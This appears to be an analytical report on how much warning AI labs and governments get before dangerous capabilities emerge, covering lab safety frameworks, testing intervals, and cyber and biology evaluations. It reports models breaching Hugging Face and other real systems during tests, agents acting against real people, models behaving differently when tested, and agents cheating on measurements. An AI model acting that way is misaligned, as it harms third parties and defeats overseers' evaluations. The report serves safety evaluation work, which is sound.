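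Kaplan nevertheless regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are consistent if compute matters mainly for testing ideas, because a company could then improve its models quickly without record-sized training runs and still be short of compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR examined.

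### Would the laboratory notice?

Both companies saw research speed up before AI could do all of it, but recognising the speedup was harder. A company that watches only for full automation can miss an earlier doubling in the pace of research. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion, but objected that the argument did not account for a substantial acceleration before full automation.

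The ways of measuring the speed-up are also poor. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse answers, and objected that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Controlled experiments are getting harder to run because people no longer want to work without AI. In February, METR (2026) quoted developers who were reluctant to submit tasks to a trial in case they had to do them unaided. If developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will underestimate the speed-up.

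Even experts in the field underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, whose work Cotra and Tadepalli both draw on, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Gradual progress inside a laboratory can also include sudden jumps. In an OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose slowly from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June, levelled off into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess for the later climb is that researchers had just got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. A laboratory that reviewed such figures twice a year could have seen none of that climb until it was over.

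### Would anyone outside?

Outsiders mostly see the models a company releases. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Including internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, and a single jump no longer explained the data well. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on Kaplan's charts, picks out three internal models from August, September and November. None was public by early December, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released.

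Even a careful outsider who noticed the change could explain it in several ways. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered whether Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, had trained an unusually large model, or was using AI to speed up its research. Todd doubted the last explanation. Only the companies hold the records of compute, staff time and experiments needed to choose between them.

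What companies publish can also lag behind what they know. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The gap between these figures and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but a doubling due to AI is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it.

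Anthropic also has a lower alert level for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this lower level. It published the review on 5 November, 113 days later. In the invented laboratory above, with research at four times its original speed, a delay that long would leave outsiders one day's warning before AI did all the work.

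## How are dangerous-capability tests turned into decisions, and how much time do they leave?

Anthropic set the danger thresholds that outsiders have been trying to check, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set their own. Each company publishes a safety framework listing the dangerous abilities it watches for, when it will test for them, and what it commits to do in response. All three have rewritten their frameworks more than once.

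### What the developers have promised

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has four danger thresholds. The first applies if a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The second applies if a model can stand in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. The third concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors. The fourth applies if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a major cause.

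GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. By itself, it will, for example, maintain its existing protections against weapons misuse and log all critical AI development work. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model in only two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one is containing the risk, and it will wait until its own safeguards are as good. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would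 set the pace.

The policy sets deadlines for reports, not tests. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report may describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication. A model that staff started using the day after the date a report describes could therefore go about seven months without a published analysis. But if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination, however long staff have already been using the model.

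OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three abilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. OpenAI tests whenever a new release or an important internal agent could plausibly cross a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover. It starts with automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign of danger. An internal Safety Advisory Group then decides whether to treat the threshold as crossed or ask for deeper study, such as having human experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership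 makes the final decision.

The High level also works as an alert level for Critical, most clearly for self-improvement. OpenAI sets High at the point where a model helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career assistant would, and expects to have made significant progress on its safeguards by then. Its leading indicator of Critical is an AI research agent better than human scientists. Its lagging indicator is AI progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, AI would have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace before the lagging indicator was met.

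Google DeepMind calls its danger thresholds critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run early warning tests often enough to have notice before a model reached one. If a model set off a warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause release or development, or take another step such as designing a more precise test. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2025, it intended to test its strongest models "regularly", but gave no number of months between tests. Version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), released in April, added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment, with little external accountability.

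METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies. Nine cover how often to test, eight include conditions for halting development, and seven cover how testers should draw out a model's full ability. Even a detailed policy may leave the hardest judgment open. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's 2025 framework is not much of a commitment because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

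### What governments ask for

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, mostly requires developers to publish their own plans and follow them. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Enterprise DNA. Developers of these models must publish a framework every year and issue a report before deploying a new or substantially changed model. According to TensorFeed, this report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. Large developers must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

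The size limit may already be too high, since Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. If California counts the operations the same way, its law would not require Anthropic to report on those models before release, although the company publishes similar documents voluntarily.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. Companies may choose to sign the Act's code of practice as one way to show that they comply. METR (2025) wrote a template for a framework under the code, which includes a section where developers estimate when their models will reach higher tiers of risk. This section is unusually useful because a developer that completes it records how much warning time it thinks it has.

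OpenAI addresses both laws in one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026. It covers harms starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly applies to models that OpenAI has released, and it covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

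A federal executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary on paper. In the first example of warning time, testers needed three weeks to confirm a result. If government testing took as long and began on the first day of access, officials would have at most nine days to decide and act before release. The company's staff might already have been using the model for months.

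### How much time is left?

The usable warning time from a repeated test is

D × log₂(T/A) − I − R,

where D is the time in which the measured ability doubles, T is the danger threshold, A is the alert level, I is the interval between tests, and R is the time needed to respond. The formula subtracts the whole interval because a model could pass the alert level the day after a test, and nobody would know until the next one.

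If the ability doubles every 129 days, close to METR's estimate of 131 days for time horizons, and the alert level is a quarter of the danger threshold, the warning time is two doublings, or 258 days (about 8.5 months). Subtracting three months between tests and two months to respond leaves 106 days, or about 3.5 months. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Usable warning time |
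|---|---|
| None | 106 days |
| Progress is twice as fast | −23 days |
| Alert level is half the danger threshold | −23 days |
| Test shows only half the model's real ability | −23 days |
| Tests come every six months | 15 days |
| Response takes four months | 45 days |
| Tests come every month | 167 days |
| Alert level is an eighth of the danger threshold | 235 days |

Doubling the speed of progress reduces the company's spare time more than doubling either the testing interval or the response time. If progress becomes twice as fast, the warning time falls from 258 days to 129, but the company still needs 152 days to run the next test and respond. The alert level matters as much as speed, but a company can choose it, and can only partly control how fast abilities improve, especially at other companies. To regain its 106 spare days after progress had doubled in speed, the company would have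 to lower the alert level to a sixteenth of the danger threshold, which its models may have passed long ago.

The margin disappears once progress is about 1.7 times as fast. METR estimated a speedup of 1.9 times for Anthropic, though dangerous abilities may not have sped up as much as general ones. A company that reached Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, would have half as much warning of every other dangerous ability that improved at the new pace.

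Safeguards can come too late even without a bottleneck. In the example, a single ability grows smoothly and the test measures exactly that ability, but the company takes the same number of days to respond however fast its models improve. Complementary tasks could make this worse by hiding how far a model is from the danger threshold. In the second row of the table, though, the company would still be 23 days late even if it knew that distance exactly.

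This calculation assumes the worst case, in which a model passes the alert level just after a test. On average, a model would pass it midway between two tests, and if progress were twice as fast, the company would then finish about three weeks early. But the example optimistically assumes that the company knows how far the alert level is from the danger threshold.

Anthropic's policy once required such a margin, a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. Its current policy uses ninefold yearly growth as an example of normal progress. At that rate, the buffer would have lasted about ten months, or five if progress were twice as fast. Anthropic dropped the requirement in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough for it to determine confidently how big a buffer it needed. If the real distance were half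 what the company believed, the 106 days would again become −23.

The same 2024 policy required a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and also after six months of improvements made after the main training. At ninefold yearly growth, compute grows fourfold in about 230 days, but if progress were twice as fast, it would take about 115. Under this rule, unlike a fixed schedule, a company would test more often as its models improved faster, but it would take just as long to respond to the results.

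### How tests miss the signal

Testers have to get the best performance they can from a model, a process called elicitation, because a determined attacker would try to do the same. OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests. It uses the highest settings it offers and the best available scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. If testers miss a technique that doubles what the model can do, they raise the alert one doubling late.

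In a public log of its policy, Anthropic (2026) records that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. It also finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because staff were improving the elicitation.

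Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months because, under the three-month deadline, its teams had tested often rather than thoroughly. In the worked example, the longer interval leaves 91 fewer days. More thorough tests would make up for that if they revealed at least 63% more ability, because an ability that doubles every 129 days grows by 63% in 91 days. Whether the change helped therefore depends on how much ability the hurried tests were missing.

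A test result can also go out of date without any change to the model. OpenAI treats each round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability because other people may later build better scaffolds. The critic that the Center for AI Safety added to its agents is one example. If a model scores half the danger threshold and a new scaffold then doubles its score, the model reaches the threshold on the day the scaffold comes out. A company that tested only new models would miss this, however often it released them.

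A test can also fail as a warning by causing the harm it was meant to warn of. In 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

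Tests run just before release don't address danger at this stage. OpenAI has since made more of its checks earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September), OpenAI argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release.

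Easy tests fail in a different way, because the strongest models all score near the top. METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours for this reason, and by May 2026 it had published no time horizon for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each measurement takes METR at least one or two weeks, partly because its software breaks and people have to check whether the agent cheated. That delay is small compared with 129 days. It would be a bigger problem if METR still could not tell afterwards whether a model was at a quarter of some threshold or already beyond it.

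In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two thresholds it then had for automated research, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. But it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Poor test results can show that a model is safely below a threshold. If the model does well on every test, testers need harder problems or expert opinion to find out how dangerous it is, and both take longer than rerunning an automated test.

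Models can also behave differently when tested, and OpenAI's framework calls for either a method that overcomes this or a deliberately high estimate of the model's ability.

### Acting before anyone is sure

The companies' best answer to these problems is to act before they have proof that a model is dangerous. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger protections against weapons misuse before deciding whether the model needed them. Google DeepMind (2025) applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

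This rule can give the company a lot of time, and more when the test is imprecise. Suppose testers know a model's ability only to within a factor of four in either direction. If the company responds as soon as the top of that range reaches the danger threshold, the middle of the range is still at a quarter of it. This has the same effect as setting the alert level at a quarter of the threshold, so the company again has 106 days to spare in the base case. Under this rule, imprecise tests lead to more false alarms rather than late ones.

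OpenAI's Astra model is the clearest test of the rule so far. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical and was pausing some internal work, the news agency ANI reported in *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin writes that OpenAI monitored everything Astra did with tools from that day. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. Experts had led the testing, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

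OpenAI gained 25 days by acting on doubt instead of waiting for confirmation. That is less than half of the two months' response time in the worked example, but some safeguards took effect at once. A company can respond very quickly if it has already built what it needs. Astra may well have been over the threshold by 7 August, though. If so, the early announcement gave no warning of the ability itself, only time for OpenAI to prepare before releasing the model to the public.

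OpenAI had about six months after the earlier warning in February, but it had not finished preparing by August. In the 2025 framework, it expected to update its rules before any model reached Critical, but according to Axios it was still rewriting them on 18 August 2026. By then it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning and was keeping its largest planned run on hold, along with a significant number of projects related to Astra and cybersecurity. Six months would have been enough for the company in the worked example, which needed two months to respond. Deciding how to handle a new level of danger evidently takes longer than switching on safeguards that already exist.

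The precautions also take a lot of computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed. It checks every token, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. A company that applied it to every model it had doubts about would use that extra computing power on many harmless ones, and the number of models in doubt will grow as tests get worse at ruling out danger.

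A company must also recognize that it is unsure before it can act cautiously. OpenAI didn't monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it was sure the model wasn't capable enough to need monitoring.

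## Do bottlenecks delay dangerous uses of AI in the same way?

Like a job, an attack takes many steps, and an AI system that fails at one may be unable to complete the attack. But attackers can use AI systems that employers would not accept.

Some of the obstacles that slow employers are unrelated to what AI can do. AT&T first had to redesign much of its business, and Waymo needs permission for each new city. An attacker doesn't have to satisfy customers, persuade a regulator or reorganise departments. Failure also harms an attacker less. A pharmacy that gave out the right medicine only one time in ten would have to close, but a criminal who breaks into one network in ten can still steal what is on it.

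An attacker can also do the missing step by hand, which is only an inconvenience for someone who isn't trying to save on wages.

### Breaking one link

Charles Jones expects weak links to hold back economic growth for decades, but he thinks they may make the dangers of AI arrive sooner. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he argues that almost all the weak links must be eliminated before growth can take off, whereas damaging a single link can be enough to do great harm. For example, a criminal could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

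In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, when output depends on two equally important tasks, having an infinite amount of one raises output by only 35%, but losing 90% of one cuts output by 87%.

That figure holds only if nobody can replace what was lost. But banks keep backups and firms find other suppliers, so real losses would often be smaller or shorter. The argument is also mostly about the damage from a successful attack, rather than how soon AI could carry one out.

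A defence also fails if any one part of it fails. Suppose a network has a hundred possible ways in, and each has an independent 99% chance of being secure. The whole network then has only a 37% chance of being secure. If AI helped its owners raise each figure to 99.9%, the network's chance would rise to 90%. Defenders therefore gain a lot by being thorough, provided they get to every weakness before an attacker finds one.

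### Four good stages and a poor one

Suppose a harmful project has five stages, all of which must succeed, and an AI system does four of them with a success rate of 0.95. The table shows what happens as it improves at the fifth.

| Success at the fifth stage | Average of the five stages | Whole project succeeds | At least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 8% | 57% |
| 0.30 | 0.82 | 24% | 94% |
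| 0.50 | 0.86 | 41% | 99% |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 73% | over 99.9% |

The average rises by about a fifth while the project's chance of success rises ninefold. A developer that set its alert level at an average of 0.90 would get the alert when the project already succeeded more than half the time. Projects with the same average can also have different chances of success. If all five stages had a success rate of 0.78, the average would match the first row, but the project would succeed 29% of the time instead of 8%.

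An end-to-end test measures the right thing, but its score can stay at zero for a long time. At an 8% success rate, ten runs of the whole project would all fail 43% of the time. If two stages each had a 10% success rate, the project would succeed less than 1% of the time, and all ten runs would fail 92% of the time. If a new model then completed each of those stages 90% of the time, it would succeed in 69% of its attempts, and the ability would appear suddenly on a chart of finished projects.

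Testing each stage separately gives much earlier notice. It would show from the start that the AI could do four stages out of five, and which one it still couldn't do. The drawback is false alarms, because nobody knows whether AI will manage the last stage in three months or ten years. A developer that brought in expensive safeguards too early might find it harder to get safeguards taken seriously later. Testers must also know what the stages are, and a model may find a route that avoids the difficult stage.

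None of these tests measures what a person and an AI can do together. Suppose a person has a 0.90 probability of completing the fifth stage but only 0.50 for each of the others. Alone, that person would finish the project about 6% of the time, and the AI alone would finish it 8% of the time. If the person does the fifth stage and the AI does the other four, they succeed 73% of the time, and perhaps more if the person uses the freed hours to do the fifth stage better. Testing the AI alone would miss nearly all of this danger.

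The last column of the table often overstates the value of repeated tries because it assumes that each try is independent. An agent that lacks a necessary skill may fail the same way each time. Failed attempts can also give the attacker away. If each failure carries a 20% chance that the authorities permanently stop the attacker, an attacker with an 8% chance per try succeeds less than a third of the time, however many tries were planned. Catching failed attempts therefore protects more against unreliable AI than against reliable AI, which rarely fails.

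### Hacking one step at a time

Much of the public evidence on AI hacking comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has studied more than 30 leading AI systems. Its narrow tests cover single skills, such as finding a weakness in a program. It also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a whole attack.

For the narrow tests, AISI calculates time horizons much as METR does, but at 80% success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. A government would then have had to plan for a fourfold rise in about nine and a half months instead of sixteen. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, later exceeded both trends.

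By that point the narrow tests were becoming too easy to measure the best models. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. Without the limit, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

In AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, an agent attempts a 32-step attack on a small company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI counts how many steps the agent completes, so the test can show progress before any agent finishes. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and a shorter one. Agents got further when they had more computing power, and the researchers saw no sign of this levelling off. A tester who uses less computing power than an attacker would therefore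 report too low a score.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range called The Last Ones. A newer version finished it in six of ten attempts and completed a second range that no model had finished before.

AISI then built harder ranges. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the hardest has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed as little as 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

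OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol thus solved none of the runs, and its later model GPT-6 Astra solved all of them. Tests of separate skills had given more warning. The security company Irregular tested both models, and the table gives the success rates from its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
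| Evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Whole multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |

The older model was already good at two of the three skills, but its success rate at whole attacks was low. The average across the three skills rose only from 77% to 84%, while the success rate at whole attacks more than doubled.

The results do not fit the five-stage example perfectly. Evasion was the weakest skill and hardly improved, so if it had been a strict bottleneck, whole attacks should hardly have improved either. Multiplying the three rates gives 41% for the older model and 52% for the newer one, a much smaller rise than Irregular found. An attack may need the first two skills several times, or it may depend on something that tests of single skills leave out. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which covers a different model, attributes the gap between models more to staying on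 course during a long operation and adapting to setbacks than to basic knowledge.

At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model still scored 0% on those multi-stage attacks, although horizons on narrow tasks had been doubling every few months for about a year. Closed models, which only their developers control, began to succeed at whole attacks a few months later. Anyone who raised the alarm over the narrow scores in early 2025 would have looked wrong for most of that year. The later successes show that the alarm would have been early rather than false, but nobody could have known that at the time.

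Averages also mislead in the cyber ranges. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US government's testing centre, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, but finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. AISI has put the cost of a full-length attempt with another model, Claude Opus 4.6, at roughly $85, and at that price ten attempts would cost about $850. An attacker might be satisfied with one success in ten, even though an employer might have no use for a worker with that success rate.

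Real networks are harder to attack than these ranges. AISI turned off the models' safeguards. Zero Energy had a set-up error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and it had no security team watching. The ranges therefore leave out much of the work of avoiding detection, which may be what models are worst at. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

How much protection this gives depends on the target. When AISI tested frontier models against a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alarm flagged none of the agents' activity. An attacker can also look for a poorly defended company rather than a hardened one, so Jones's point about weak links applies to a whole country's networks.

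### Biology needs hands

Biological projects require physical laboratory work, a bottleneck that most hacking lacks. Scores on written questions don't reflect this bottleneck. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Novices can use AI's knowledge too, at least for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and better than experts on some tasks.

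The research group Active Site tested whether this carries over to a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the making of a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet. The others could also use the best AI models available, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

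Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

Counting only the people who finished leaves out partial progress. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them the AI group had a higher completion rate. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because nobody can complete a later step without getting through the earlier ones. On the easiest core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6, which includes the possibility of no benefit.

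So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against an enormous benefit for novices than against a moderate one.

Written tests had nonetheless made those models look more useful to beginners than they were. This was partly because novices could not always tell when the AI was wrong. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner, but got them right no more often than the other group, because the AI often suggested the wrong ones for one of the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do physical tasks. Over the weeks, people with AI became less confident that it was helping, while people without it became more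 confident that it would have helped them.

The UK government has described the evidence more alarmingly. Its announcement of AISI's first report on AI trends said that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. Both findings may be right, since AI could help someone with a single procedure while a long sequence of procedures remained too difficult.

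Neither finding applies to the attacker in the five-stage example who can already do the hard stage. Someone trained in laboratory work would have little need for YouTube and would be better at spotting bad advice, so the trial may understate the danger from such a person. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. It used models from the summer of 2025, so repeating it with current ones would be far more useful than another written test.

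### Half a year's head start

The AI models best at hacking have so far been closed. Their developers can monitor how people use them, block suspicious customers and withdraw a model if something goes wrong. Developers can do none of this once copies of an open-weight model are on other people's computers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

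Open-weight models trail the best closed models by some months, so testing a closed model gives advance notice of what anyone may soon be able to download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. In July, it estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI has also measured the gap and collects its results in *Open-weight models*.

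| Published | Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Single hacking skills | 4 to 5 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | A whole attack | just under 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking overall | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not show whether the gap is widening, because the two organisations use different tests. Mantell and Stewart also caution that some of the hacking scores in Epoch's October comparison come from only a few tests. Comparing AISI's two rows is more informative, because GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February on single skills but only one from November on a whole attack. A bottleneck would produce this pattern. However, AISI considers the evidence from its ranges weaker because it has so few of them, and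 it cannot tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

The lag is shorter, about three months, if one success is enough. Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones in April, and Kimi K3 finished it in one of ten attempts in July. Matching the closed models' six or seven successes in ten takes longer. A company that is attacked once a year cares mostly about how reliable the attackers' software is, but a government protecting thousands of companies has to plan for the first success.

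Defenders can use the interval only if they hear about the danger early in it. Mathrubhumi reported that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. AISI published the Zero Energy result on 1 December, 89 days later. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own agents acted against real people during one of them, and that it resumed most testing around the start of October.

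If an open-weight model matches GPT-6 Astra six months after Astra's launch, it will arrive on about 3 March 2027. An organisation that needed 161 days to prepare, like the developer in the first example, would be ready in time, on 11 February, if it started when OpenAI announced Astra, but too late, on 11 May, if it waited for AISI's result. If the open-weight model took four months instead of six, even starting at the announcement would be too late.

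AISI warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jumps. In October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, still scored slightly below GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on Epoch's hacking index, six months after those two came out. Developers can lengthen the gap by delaying the release of weights. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model while it finished safety work. Such a delay helps only until a competitor releases an equally capable model.

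In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to get ready. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed they could restrict the most powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users, and agreed. But restrictions that last only six months can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to find and fix weaknesses. When AISI used AI models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, every model it tried found something worth fixing.

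The time before an open-weight version arrives mainly benefits organisations that have access to the best closed models and staff who can act on what those models find. A large bank may have both, but a small firm with weak defences, like the one simulated in The Last Ones, may have neither, and it is also the easiest target once the open-weight version arrives. Defenders can do less with the time in biology, because new vaccines and better ventilation take much longer to reach everybody than a software repair, which a company can send to all its customers at once.

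Even in software, publishing a security fix can help attackers before it protects anyone. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The model did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

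## Which measurements and policies would give more notice?

Better measurements and slower development can increase usable warning time by lengthening the warning, and preparation can increase it by shortening the time needed to respond. The Firefox users whom GLM-5.3 could have attacked needed faster updates more than an earlier warning.

### Measuring what is still missing

A company that tests each stage of a project separately could report the lowest score beside the average without running more tests. In the earlier five-stage example, the lowest score rises from 0.10 to 0.90 while the average rises only from 0.78 to 0.94. For hacking, some results of this kind are already public, since AISI reports how many steps of an attack an agent completes and Irregular gives success rates for separate skills.

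The lowest of several scores is the one most likely to be low by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time at each of five stages, and testers try each stage 20 times. The lowest of the five scores will average about 69%, so the agent will seem to have a weak stage when it has none, and will look safer than it is. With 90 tries per stage, the lowest score will average about 75%, but this takes four and a half times as much testing. A weak stage may also matter less than it seems, as evasion apparently did in Irregular's tests.

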